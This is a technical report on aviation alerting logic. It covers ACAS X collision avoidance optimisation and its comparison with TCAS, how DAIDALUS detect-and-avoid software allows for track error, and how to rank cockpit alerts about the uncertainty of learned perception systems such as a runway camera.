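### A toy version with two actions

Suppose an aircraft will pass a second one in 30 seconds, and the second is climbing towards the first's altitude. In each five-second step, the second aircraft has a 20% chance of levelling off, which would end the danger. The system can alert once or not at all, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000.

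A late alert is less likely to prevent a collision. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) uses ICAO's standard pilot model, in which the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Under this model, an aircraft in level flight climbs or descends about 340 feet in the 20 seconds after an alert, but only about 90 feet in the first 10. The collision probabilities in the next table are invented to reflect this difference.

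| Time left | Chance of collision after an alert | Silence (alert costs 1) | Alert (alert costs 1) | Silence (alert costs 20) | Alert (alert costs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 80% | 800 | 801 | 800 | 820 |
| 10 s | 20% | 640 | 201 | 640 | 220 |
| 15 s | 2% | 161 | 21 | 176 | 40 |
| 20 s | 0.5% | 17 | 6 | 32 | 25 |
| 25 s | 0.2% | 4.8 | 3 | 20 | 22 |
| 30 s | 0.1% | 2.4 | 2 | 16 | 21 |

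The calculation starts in the top row. With 5 seconds left, the pilot can't respond in time, so an alert would only add its own cost. At 10 seconds, silence has a cost of 640, which is 80% of the best value in the row above. Alerting has a total cost of 220, including 20 for the alert itself, so it is better. Each further row repeats this comparison. At 25 seconds, silence has a cost of 20, which is 80% of 25, while alerting immediately has a cost of 22. The best policy is therefore to stay silent until 20 seconds remain and alert then if the other aircraft is still climbing.

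If an alert costs only 1, the best moment is 30 seconds. At a cost of 100, it is 15 seconds.

| Cost of an alert | Time left at the alert | Alerts per 1,000 encounters | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 1,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 s | 640 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15 s | 512 | 10.2 |

A higher penalty for alerting delays the alert, so more encounters resolve without one, but pilots have less time to avoid a collision in the rest. The single-decision threshold for weighing a miss against a false alert would trigger an alert at 30 seconds in all three cases, because it compares alerting now with never alerting, and the chance of a collision without an alert is 26%.

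### Nine rounds of retuning

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated it by simulating millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. All nine versions of the logic they tested over 15 months were substantially safer than TCAS.

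The early versions of ACAS X would still have been a nuisance in the cockpit. Researchers replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded in 21 busy terminal areas. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of them told the pilot to climb or descend, which disrupts traffic most. The first version also reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, its advisories changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54% more advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow.

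This behaviour arose because the computer was given too low a penalty for changing direction, not because of a programming error. The analysts raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that depended on the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. They also raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second infinite. The reversal penalty acts similarly to hysteresis, because it keeps small changes in the estimated state from flipping the advisory.

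The analysts examined hundreds of encounters individually to find such problems. In one, TCAS issued a descending crew three successive instructions, first to continue down through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, and then to level off. The retuned ACAS X issued a single, slightly later instruction to level off, which the crew already intended to do.

### Results against TCAS

The next table compares the last of the nine versions with TCAS. It gives both figures where the paper's text and summary table disagree.

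| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of near mid-air collision | −59% |
| All alerts | −50% or −59% |
| Climb and descend alerts | −28% |
| Alerts at 500-foot visual separation | −67% |
| Reversals | −65% or −68% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | +6% |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without any system, about 36 remained with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X also halved the risk caused by advisories in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. Strengthened advisories became more common because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should work and strengthens it if necessary.

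The alert figures could be too favourable. The analysts repeatedly tuned the logic on the same recorded encounters they used for the final comparison. The recordings also came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably contain few encounters in which only ACAS X would alert.

EUROCONTROL's study avoids both problems. It tested a later version on European radar data and included encounters in which either or both systems would issue a resolution advisory. ACAS X still issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS. This strongly supports the reduction in alerts. The safety gain was smaller than in the American study. In simulations equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, the safety benefit was 16–24% greater than with TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one of two pilots did not.

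EUROCONTROL also looked for measures on which ACAS X did worse. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective. ACAS X issued resolution advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. Because a crew might still be alarmed to receive no advisory, EUROCONTROL recommends telling pilots in training that this will happen in some very close encounters.

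### Objections to the optimisation

The computed policy is optimal only if aircraft behave as the model assumes. In the toy version, suppose the other aircraft actually levels off in only 5% of steps and the chances after an alert stay the same. With an alert penalty of 20, the best time to alert would be with 25 seconds left, but the table would still wait until 20. TCAS has the same weakness in a cruder form because it projects current movements in a straight line.

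Developers can reduce the risk by testing the logic on encounters from a different source. EUROCONTROL built its encounter model from 12 million flight hours of radar data, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. It removed the effects of recorded TCAS advisories so that the simulated aircraft did not react to alerts that ACAS X might never issue. Because it did not model future traffic, EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring the system in service. Katz (2025) calls the results of such validation crucial to regulatory acceptance.

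Pilots also vary in how quickly they respond. A transition model can represent this by giving the pilot a fixed chance of starting to respond in each second. With a chance of 20%, the average wait is 5 seconds, but about one pilot in nine has still not responded after 10 seconds. Kochenderfer and colleagues list this kind of response model as further research, and Holland and colleagues say that ACAS X accounts for uncertain pilot response. EUROCONTROL tested only the standard response and no response at all.

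The cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make pilots trust later ones less, is a harder problem. EUROCONTROL also warns of it, but its pilot models assume that pilots respond the same way however many false alerts they have already had. The penalty assigned to an alert therefore has to represent this loss of trust, and no experiment has established how large the loss is.

Only the ratios between the optimisation's penalties matter, because multiplying them all by ten would give the same policy, but those ratios are hard to defend. In the toy version, alerting at 20 seconds instead of 30 gives 360 fewer alerts and 2.2 more collisions per 1,000 encounters. Nobody can deduce from first principles whether that is acceptable. Rorie and Sadler, at NASA's Ames Research Center, found that pilots unanimously wanted alerts to stay active closer to the ground, provided that nuisance alerts there did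 not increase much.

Holland and colleagues dealt with this by treating the costs as adjustable settings and judging them by their results. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure and adjusted the costs until it nearly did. An infinite cost for a second reversal is indefensible as an estimate of harm, but it stopped the repeated reversals. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS makes the choice of costs less arbitrary because pilots, controllers and regulators already accept TCAS, but it also makes the approach depend on having an accepted system for comparison.

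### Standards, approvals and service

ACAS Xa is the version intended to replace TCAS on airliners. Other versions serve purposes such as parallel approaches, light aircraft, and detect-and-avoid on unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu). The American standard for ACAS Xa is RTCA DO-385, according to GlobalSpec, and the European one is ED-256. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019) corrected problems found in the first implementations, and a full revision followed in 2023.

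The FAA has had an equipment approval standard for ACAS Xa since February 2020, and it stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS II standard in March 2022. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has allowed large turbine aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1 since March 2025. In a draft of the regulation, EASA described ACAS Xa as the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS version 7.1 in European airspace.

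Sources disagree about whether airlines already use ACAS X. An undated FAA presentation lists no certifications or applications under the 2020 standard, but the International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is in use and replaces TCAS when airlines renew their avionics. The presentation may be older. Either way, the comparisons with TCAS described above come from simulations, not airline service.

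American law may speed up adoption of ACAS Xa. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The proposed ALERT Act would have the FAA require ACAS Xa on certain turbine aeroplanes (AVweb, *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*). A revised version sets a deadline of the end of 2031 for collision avoidance systems (Reuters, *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms*, 2026). In November, House and Senate leaders agreed in principle on a related requirement for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but Congress had not yet passed it (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

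### What a runway detector would need

A designer could set up the same kind of decision process for the runway detector. The state would include whether the detector is wrong, by how much, how much time remains and whether the crew can see the runway. The actions would be silence and a function alert, and the designer would use dynamic programming to find the best moment to alert. The mathematics would be the same as for traffic, but the designer would have to find the probabilities.

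ACAS X can weight its possible states because engineers can measure how accurately its sensors report range, bearing and altitude. The nearest equivalent for the detector is a calibrated spread around the runway's corners, but such spreads proved unreliable in the fog landing at Charlotte. If the spread is much too narrow, nearly all the weight falls on the wrong states and the policy issues no alert.

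The designer would also need to replace the model of aircraft motion with a transition model for errors. How long the system should wait for a wrong detection to correct itself depends on how often errors last one frame, ten frames or the whole approach. Dario and colleagues tested separate images, so their results can't supply these figures. Recorded approaches could, if they contained enough failures.

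Encounter simulation is even harder to copy. Dangerous encounters are so rare that EUROCONTROL had to generate them. It took the characteristics of aircraft that passed fairly close to each other and set the horizontal distance to less than 500 feet. This is reasonable because when aircraft pass fairly close to each other, the exact distance is largely a matter of chance. An encounter can also be described by a short list of positions, speeds and manoeuvres, which a computer can recombine in realistic proportions.

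An image has no such short list. A detector may fail because of wet tarmac, a shadow or a pattern that no engineer would think to vary. Developers can add synthetic fog or noise, but they don't know how often images in service would cause the same errors. A simulator could render a billion approaches and still leave out the condition that matters, and the number of runs would then make the results look more certain than they are.

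Testing of ACAS X gives less assurance about its perception than about its decisions. EUROCONTROL says that developers tested the logic for choosing advisories on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the surveillance and tracking software on only tens of thousands, often from flight trials. Even 30,000 hours without a fault would only show, with 95% confidence, that faults occur less than once in 10,000 hours. EUROCONTROL cites two recent tracking bugs in TCAS equipment that had passed careful validation. Finding and fixing them took more than a year.

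ACAS Xa normally uses the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but it also measures their range and bearing by interrogating their transponders. If the two disagree, or the broadcast data are poor, it switches to its own measurements for the rest of the encounter. Landing software could similarly compare the position a network estimates from camera images with the position from satellite navigation, without a model of why the network fails.

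Such a comparison would also make the decision problem smaller. The state could contain the disagreement between the two positions, the aircraft's height and the time left, all of which the software can measure or estimate. Engineers already have good models of how an aircraft moves on approach. They would still need data on how large disagreements develop and how crews respond to alerts about them. They also have no predecessor like TCAS from which to learn how many of these alerts crews will accept.

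## Detect-and-avoid alerts for remote pilots

The pilot of an unmanned aircraft can't see nearby traffic directly, so every traffic alert depends on tracks, the positions and velocities that software estimates from sensor readings. US rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to remain "well clear" of them. Abramson, Refai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* that a pilot on board can judge this by eye, but software needs "well clear" defined in numbers. A detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby traffic, alerts the pilot to conflicts one or two minutes ahead, and shows which headings or altitudes would avoid them.

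The tracks come from three kinds of sensor. Some aircraft broadcast their own position and velocity (ADS-B). Others carry only a transponder, which the system interrogates to measure range and bearing. Aircraft with neither are called non-cooperative, and the system has to find them with radar or a camera.

### Well clear in numbers

NASA's detect-and-avoid software is called DAIDALUS. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, give its default definition. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 feet vertically and meet one of two horizontal conditions. Either they are already within 4,000 feet of each other, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet and the following time is between 0 and 35 seconds:

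τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance, D is 4,000 feet and c is the rate at which the distance is shrinking. Because of this time limit, fast-closing aircraft stop being well clear while still miles apart.

For non-cooperative aircraft, Abramson and colleagues use a simpler definition without a time limit. The protected volume is a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet that extends 450 feet above and below the drone.

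### Preventive, corrective and warning alerts

The American standard for these systems is DO-365, from the standards body RTCA. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) lists DO-365C Change 1, dated March 2025, as published and DO-365D as in preparation. In February 2026, the FAA signed an equipment approval standard based on DO-365C Change 1.

Williams, Mofle and Choi (2021), in *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, set out the alerts as they stood in an earlier revision, DO-365B:

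| Alert | Condition | Level | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Traffic will pass 450 to 700 feet above or below | Caution | "Traffic, monitor" |
| Corrective | Loss of well clear in about 55 seconds | Caution | "Traffic, avoid" |
| Warning | Loss of well clear in about 25 seconds | Warning | "Traffic, maneuver now", twice |

After a preventive alert, the pilot should hold altitude and watch the other aircraft. After a corrective alert, the pilot should work out a manoeuvre and, if there is time, ask air traffic control before flying it. After a warning, the pilot should manoeuvre before contacting air traffic control. Although the preventive alert is a caution, it requires no manoeuvre, and Williams and colleagues point out that it therefore matches the FAA's definition of an advisory.

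The standard leaves designers some room in setting the horizontal threshold. According to *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems* (Theunissen, 2024), the system must alert if the other aircraft will enter the hazard zone, which extends 4,000 feet horizontally. It must not give a warning about an aircraft that stays more than 1.2 nautical miles away, or a corrective alert about one that stays more than 1.5 nautical miles away. An alert is optional between these limits because tracks contain errors.

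### One encounter with and without track error

Suppose a drone flies at 100 knots, and a light aircraft approaches from the opposite direction at 140 knots, at the same altitude but 3,000 feet to one side. They close at 240 knots, or 405 feet per second. They stop being well clear 36 seconds before closest approach, when they are still almost 2.5 nautical miles apart. With perfect tracks and a threshold of 4,000 feet, the corrective alert comes 55 seconds before they stop being well clear, or 91 seconds before closest approach.

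Now suppose the track has a sideways velocity error of 10 knots, which makes the light aircraft seem to drift away. At 17 feet per second, the error adds about 1,500 feet to the predicted miss distance over 91 seconds. The software therefore predicts a miss of about 4,500 feet and gives no alert. The error adds less distance as the remaining time shrinks, and the prediction drops below 4,000 feet when 59 seconds remain. By then the aircraft are only 23 seconds from losing well clear, so the first alert the pilot gets is a warning.

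An error of the same size can also make an alert switch on and off repeatedly. If the light aircraft were going to pass 5,000 feet away, and the error swung between 10 knots in one direction and 10 knots in the other, the miss distance predicted 90 seconds ahead would swing between about 3,500 and 6,500 feet. This could continue for half a minute before the predictions settled above 4,000 feet and the alert stayed off.

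A fixed position error doesn't grow with time in this way, but changing position errors produce velocity errors. At 3 nautical miles, a bearing error of 1 degree shifts the aircraft's estimated position about 320 feet sideways. A velocity computed from two bearings taken 10 seconds apart, with independent errors of that typical size, would typically be wrong by 27 knots. Trackers do better by combining many readings. Even so, Theunissen finds that velocity error causes most missed and incorrect alerts when the track comes from radar or from Mode C, an older type of transponder. ADS-B tracks are much better because the other aircraft reports its own velocity.

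Some encounters are so close to a threshold that noise determines the result. Partly for this reason, ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, failed some of the test encounters in DO-365B, and the standard includes agreed exemptions for it.

### How DAIDALUS allows for track error

DAIDALUS projects both aircraft along straight lines and calculates when they would stop being well clear. RTCA chose it as the reference implementation for DO-365. Its sensor uncertainty mitigation adds four steps:

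1. The tracker supplies variances and covariances for the position and velocity of both aircraft.
2. For horizontal errors, the software finds the direction in which the uncertainty is largest, and takes the standard deviation in that direction.
3. It multiplies this by a chosen number of standard deviations and adds the results for the two aircraft.
4. It alerts if any combination of true positions and velocities within those limits could lead to a loss of well clear in the alert time.

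The second step uses the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For example, if the east and north velocities each have a standard deviation of 5 knots and their covariance is 15, the eigenvalues are 40 and 10. The standard deviation in the worst direction is √40, or 6.3 knots, so an allowance of two standard deviations is 12.6 knots.

The protected volume therefore grows and shrinks with the size of the errors the tracker reports. As in ACAS X, the uncertainty changes the hazard alert, and the pilot doesn't get a separate alert about the track. The table shows the encounter above with different velocity allowances.

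| Track error | Allowance | First alert before loss of well clear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55 s | Corrective |
| 10 knots | None | 23 s | Warning |
| 10 knots | 2 knots | 38 s | Corrective |
| 10 knots | 10 knots | At least 55 s | Corrective |

Narkawicz and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove that the algorithm reports every loss of well clear if the true errors stay within the allowance and both aircraft fly straight. The guarantee therefore depends on the tracker's error estimates. In the table, the allowance is two standard deviations, so it is 10 knots when the tracker correctly reports a standard deviation of 5 knots. If the tracker reports 1 knot instead, the allowance is only 2 knots and the corrective alert comes 17 seconds late.

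A designer can also cause this delay deliberately. Over a long distance, even a small velocity allowance covers a wide range of future positions, so DAIDALUS can use fewer standard deviations when the aircraft are far apart. In the settings that Abramson and colleagues tested, the multiplier at 3 nautical miles was a fifth of its value at close range. With those settings, the allowance in the example would be only 2 knots when the corrective alert was due, even if the tracker reported its uncertainty accurately.

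DAIDALUS has a second method, which alerts when the probability of a loss of well clear might exceed a threshold p. It uses a margin of √(1/p − 1) standard deviations, which is 4.4 for p = 5%. If errors were normally distributed, 1.6 would be enough. The larger margin works for any shape of error distribution, so it still works if extreme errors are more common than expected, but it can't correct a standard deviation that is too small.

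### Fewer late alerts, and what they cost

DO-365B comes with 444 en-route test encounters, including 302 in which the system must alert and 84 in which it must not. Theunissen used them to compare a prototype with two simple rules, one that alerts at the edge of the 4,000-foot hazard zone and one that alerts at 1.2 nautical miles. Like DAIDALUS, the prototype varies the reported positions and velocities by scaled standard deviations. It also uses sensor-dependent thresholds, M-of-N filtering and a delay before an alert ends.

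| Track source and rule | Late or missed | Early | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, 4,000 feet | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, 1.2 nautical miles | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, prototype | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Mode C, 4,000 feet | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Mode C, 1.2 nautical miles | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Mode C, prototype | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

The first two columns of results are shares of the 302 encounters that required an alert, and the last is a share of the 84 in which an alert was prohibited. Moving the threshold outwards reduces late alerts but increases early and false ones. The prototype reduces late alerts more than the wider threshold does, and with Mode C it gives 24 false alerts, one more than the narrow threshold.

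These figures probably overstate the prototype's performance, because Theunissen chose its settings using the same encounters. Even if they are accurate, the Mode C problem remains mostly unsolved. If ten encounters like the 84 occurred for every one that needed an alert, only about a quarter of the alerts from Mode C tracks would be true. Theunissen considers some false alerts unavoidable with this sensor. More filtering could remove some, but it could also delay alerts, and when an aircraft suddenly turns towards the drone, the standard requires an alert within 5 seconds of the aircraft entering the hazard zone.

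DO-365B reports DAIDALUS results only for encounters that require an alert, so it doesn't show how many false alerts the mitigation adds. Abramson and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They simulated more than 80,000 encounters between slow drones and non-cooperative aircraft, using a radar range of 3 nautical miles and a computer model of the pilot. They scored the severity of each loss of well clear from 0% to 100% (a collision) and compared the totals with and without avoidance manoeuvres.

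With noisy tracks and no mitigation, 16.2% of the severity remained after the pilot model responded, more than twice as much as with perfect tracks. DAIDALUS's mitigation nearly matched the result for perfect tracks when the horizontal allowance was at least three standard deviations. But the most cautious settings more than doubled the number of pilot actions per encounter compared with unmitigated noise. Large allowances also rule out so many headings that the display switches early to recovery guidance, which should appear only when a loss of well clear is unavoidable. Abramson and colleagues judged two standard deviations the best compromise.

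Fixed buffers did nearly as well. Extending the horizontal threshold from 2,200 to 3,342 feet cut the remaining severity to 8.0%, and adding a vertical buffer cut it to 6.5%, comparable to DAIDALUS's best results. The researchers suggest that the fixed buffers happened to suit this radar's average noise. An allowance that adjusts to the reported error should be more useful when the error varies a lot, but only if the reported error is accurate.

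No allowance can make up for a short sensor range. At a closing speed of 240 knots, an aircraft that appears on the radar at 3 nautical miles is about 40 seconds from the 2,200-foot cylinder. Abramson and colleagues set the corrective alert for 60 seconds before the aircraft reaches the cylinder, so the alert would come at least 20 seconds late.

### Remote pilots in the simulator

NASA researchers did most of the research behind the alert times in DO-365, and Abramson and colleagues used the response model derived from simulations with human pilots. Williams and colleagues, at the FAA, tested the alerts on 32 pilots of large drones. The pilots flew two scenarios of about 50 minutes each while searching for fires with a camera. Each pilot met 18 aircraft that triggered a preventive alert, and 8 of these then triggered a corrective alert or a warning by climbing or descending towards the drone.

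Half the pilots received the preventive alert as a caution, with a yellow symbol, a text message and a spoken message. The other half received it as an advisory, with only a white symbol. The analysis covers 27 pilots and excludes 5 who manoeuvred in response to the preventive alert itself.

| Measure | Caution | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of well clear | 7 of 100 | 6 of 111 |
| Average severity, from 0 to 100 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
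| Worst severity | 11 | 31 |
| Traffic called out late when it later manoeuvred | 4% | 24% |

Pilots in the advisory group often noticed the traffic much later than those in the other group. In a sample of their late callouts before a manoeuvre, the median delay was about 12 seconds. Yet when a warning followed, the two groups' response times were statistically equivalent within a margin of about 3 seconds. The researchers conclude that the lower alert rank would not compromise traffic avoidance, though they call the results preliminary.

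The data include too few losses of well clear to rule out a loss rate about 5 percentage points higher in the advisory group, even if every encounter is treated as independent. The pilots had also trained until they could answer every alert in time, and they met traffic every few minutes. A remote pilot who sees an alert once a month may need the earlier prompt more than these pilots did.

The five excluded pilots, about one in six, manoeuvred after an alert that required only monitoring, including two who received it as a silent advisory. After the flights, only 17 of the 32 pilots could identify the corrective symbol without its sound or text. The preventive and corrective symbols look alike in the caution version, but the advisory group did little better. An additional alert meaning "this track is uncertain" would add another symbol to a set that trained pilots already confuse.

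### Learned detectors and the covariance they report

A camera is lighter than a radar and could also find non-cooperative aircraft, with a neural network drawing a box around each aircraft in the image. A tracker would then turn the boxes into positions and velocities, which DAIDALUS or a similar algorithm could use like any other track. The tracker needs a covariance for each box. Developers can set a fixed covariance from test data or have the network predict one for each box, as the runway-corner networks do.

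A single camera measures direction well but has to infer distance, for example from an aircraft's apparent size. A light aircraft with a 36-foot wingspan covers about 0.17 degrees at 2 nautical miles, or 8 to 9 pixels if each pixel covers 0.02 degrees.

Suppose such an aircraft approaches head-on at a closing speed of 240 knots. As the light on its wings changes, the network's boxes go from 5% too wide to 5% too narrow over 10 seconds, an error of less than half a pixel. The aircraft's true distance falls from 16,200 to 12,150 feet, but its apparent distance falls only from about 15,400 to 12,800, so the closing speed appears to be 156 knots. By then the aircraft is 25 seconds from the 2,200-foot cylinder, but the software calculates 40.

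Allowing two standard deviations for speed and distance doesn't prevent a late warning if the tracker assumes that errors are independent from frame to frame. With ten frames a second and a typical range error of 5%, the tracker assumes that a hundred errors nearly cancel out, so it estimates a standard deviation of about 14 knots in the closing speed, when the actual error is 84 knots. Even with the allowance, the software calculates that about 33 seconds remain. That is above the warning threshold of 30 seconds, so the remote pilot gets a corrective alert and may call air traffic control when it is already time to turn.

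In this example, the error estimate for each box is about right, but the mistake is treating a hundred related errors as independent. An overconfident network would make this worse by underestimating the error of each box, as the runway-corner network sometimes seems to have done in fog. An underconfident network would enlarge the protected volume and cause more unnecessary alerts.

Many aircraft broadcast their positions, which gives developers an advantage they lack on the runway approach. A camera system can compare its tracks with the broadcasts throughout a flight and measure how large its errors are and how long they last. The tracker can then use a larger covariance or estimate the slowly changing part of the error separately. The comparison is less informative about gliders and other aircraft that don't broadcast, the aircraft the camera is meant to find.

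The network produces no covariance for an aircraft it misses. If glare blinds the camera, the remote pilot gets no hazard alert and can't look outside to check. This is the strongest case in detect-and-avoid for a function alert, because without one the pilot can't tell an empty sky from a detector failure. The case is similar when a track is too poor to use. Theunissen notes that if the possible true states include both a hazard and a clearly safe pass, the uncertainty is too large for a reliable alert. He suggests shortening the alert time, which gives the track time to improve but leaves the pilot less time to respond.

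A learned traffic detector may be close to service in Europe. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, expected an AI-based traffic detection system to be "potentially certified early in 2026", with continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unclear whether EASA has since approved the system. CAPA doesn't describe how the system alerts a pilot or say whether it reports its own uncertainty, so the system can't yet serve as a precedent for either kind of alert.

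## Warning, caution or advisory: ranking alerts about model uncertainty

Detect-and-avoid alerts rise from caution to warning as a loss of well clear gets closer. The rule for flight crew alerts on large aeroplanes also ranks them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and respond to it. An uncertainty score gives neither of these times, so a designer has to base the rank on something else.

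### What the crew-alerting rule requires

The table combines the FAA rule with the FAA's guidance on how to meet it.

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Usual presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Light and text, with a tone or voice |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | Light and text, with a tone or voice |
| Advisory | Soon | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Text where the crew regularly look |

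Warnings and cautions must both reach the crew through at least two senses, so a caution interrupts them about as much as a warning does. An advisory is much less disruptive than either. A designer who is unsure about an alert therefore reduces disruption very little by ranking it as a caution instead of a warning.

Some warnings are so urgent that the crew would lose too much time looking up what a general light and tone meant. These time-critical warnings, such as those for windshear and terrain, have their own voice message or tone and appear directly in front of each pilot. They have the highest priority, followed by other warnings, cautions and then advisories. Normally only one alert sounds at a time, but a more urgent one can interrupt it.

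Designers must limit the use of red and amber on the flight deck for anything other than warnings and cautions, so that the colours keep their meaning. The FAA accepts both colours on weather radar and terrain displays. A runway box that turned amber at 70% confidence and red at 40% would be hard to defend, because the colours would stand for degrees of doubt.

Every alert must also let the crew identify the condition and work out what to do, and it must disappear when the condition ends. An alert with hysteresis might start when 8 of the last 10 frames are flagged and end when the count falls to 3, so it stays on at 4. The designer therefore has to define the condition over a period, for example as the detector having been unreliable within the last second.

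The rule predates learned perception in aviation. The FAA amended it in 2010, for the first time since 1977, to cover electronic displays and voice alerts as well as coloured lights. The European text, in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* (2003), has nearly the same wording and dates from 2011, with a 2015 revision to an appendix of the guidance. Neither authority appears to have changed its rule or guidance since 2025. The FAA still lists its 2010 guidance as active, and its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, which has deadlines in December 2026, includes nothing on crew alerting. In 2023, the Certification Management Team recommended that regulators and industry review the guidance together, partly because its definitions of an alert message and a failure flag overlap.

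### Doubt and urgency

The cost rule for choosing a threshold shows why a score can't determine an alert's rank. The table applies the rule, with invented costs, to two points on an approach. A go-around means breaking off the landing and climbing away.

| Situation | Response | Cost if unneeded | Cost of a missed error | Respond if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles out, instrument guidance working | Glance at the instruments | 1 | 1 | 50% |
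| 100 feet up, camera is the only guidance | Go around | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

A missed error has little effect at 3 nautical miles because the crew is already following the instruments, so they don't need to respond even if there is a 40% chance that the detector is wrong. At 100 feet, they should go around even if that chance is only 2%.

The score can only help decide whether to alert, and the alert's rank has to depend on the response the crew must make and the time left to make it. FAA guidance allows the rank to vary with the phase of flight or the state of the aircraft, provided the designer states which information it depends on. For the runway detector, that information would include at least the aircraft's height and whether other guidance is working. The height should come from a radio altimeter or another independent source, because a detector that has misplaced the runway also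 gives the wrong height.

The FAA's definition of a crew response includes a "search for additional information". If a quick look at another instrument counts as an immediate response, almost any alert that prompts one would qualify as a warning. The guidance on colour supports a narrower reading, since it reserves red for conditions that require an immediate action or decision. An alert that requires a check within the next half minute is better ranked as a caution.

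### How autoland and navigation alerts are ranked

Airliners that can land automatically already alert their crews when they lose part of that ability. ManualsHive's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes two amber "autoland advisory" messages. "NO LAND 3" means a fault has occurred but the system can still land the aircraft safely, and "NO AUTOLAND" means it can't land the aircraft automatically. Both are amber advisories, although the second loss is much greater. That makes sense if the crew still has time to change its plan in both cases. Amber is a less helpful choice. The rule permits it for advisories, but the FAA's guidance recommends giving advisories a different colour from cautions.

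The requirements are stricter when a fault means that the crew can't continue. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.119 Mode selection and switching* (2022), which covers landings in very poor visibility, requires the system to announce any such fault unambiguously to each pilot, so that they can act "without further interpretation". A message such as "runway confidence 62%" would not meet this requirement, because the pilots would have to interpret the number before acting.

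Alerts about straying from the approach path are also based on what the crew can still do. EASA's *CS AWO.B.SACATI.113 Flight path and speed control* (2022) ties the alert to the largest deviation from which a pilot can still land safely without exceptional skill. The alert must follow within a second, and an 8-of-10 filter on camera frames could use up 0.8 seconds of that.

Satellite navigation applies the same principle to uncertainty. A receiver with a vertical protection level of 20 metres gives no alert on an approach with a 35-metre alert limit, but would give one if the limit were 10 metres. The same uncertainty can therefore trigger an alert in one operation and not in another.

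### Four cases

| Case | Proposed rank | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector unsure at 3 nautical miles, instrument guidance working | Advisory | Caution if the crew needs the camera later in the approach |
| Detector unsure at 200 feet, no other guidance | Warning | Unnecessary if the pilot can see the runway |
| Possible obstacle on the runway, 30% confidence | Caution far out, warning close in | No alert if the real probability is far below 30% |
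| Out-of-distribution flag, output correct | No alert | Same rank as an unsure detector if nothing confirms the output |

If the camera model becomes uncertain 3 nautical miles from the runway, the crew has lost a backup and has 90 seconds before reaching the runway. The nearest precedent is "NO LAND 3", an alert for reduced capability that still allows a safe landing. An advisory is suitable because the crew can read it at the next scan of the displays. The crew should get an alert even though the FAA accepts that the failure of one sensor among several may not need one, because they should know about the problem before relying on the camera as a backup if the instrument guidance fails. If the procedure requires a working camera below a certain height, a caution is more appropriate because the crew has to decide whether to continue.

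An alert's rank can then rise without any change in the score. If the instrument guidance failed a mile from the runway while the advisory was showing, the camera would become the only guidance, and the crew would need an immediate alert that the camera was unreliable too.

Suppose a model guiding an aircraft to land becomes unsure at 200 feet. On a normal 3-degree descent at 120 knots, the aircraft loses about 10.6 feet per second, so it is about 19 seconds from the ground. If the pilot took 5 seconds to respond, as in ICAO's standard model for collision avoidance, the aircraft would lose 53 feet before the go-around began. A caution allows for a later response, but the pilot has no time to delay without another source of guidance or a view of the runway. The US Department of Transportation (2013) also lists a general duty for designers to warn crews of unsafe system operating conditions.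 The alert should probably be a time-critical warning with its own voice message, so that the pilot doesn't have to look down to find out what has failed.

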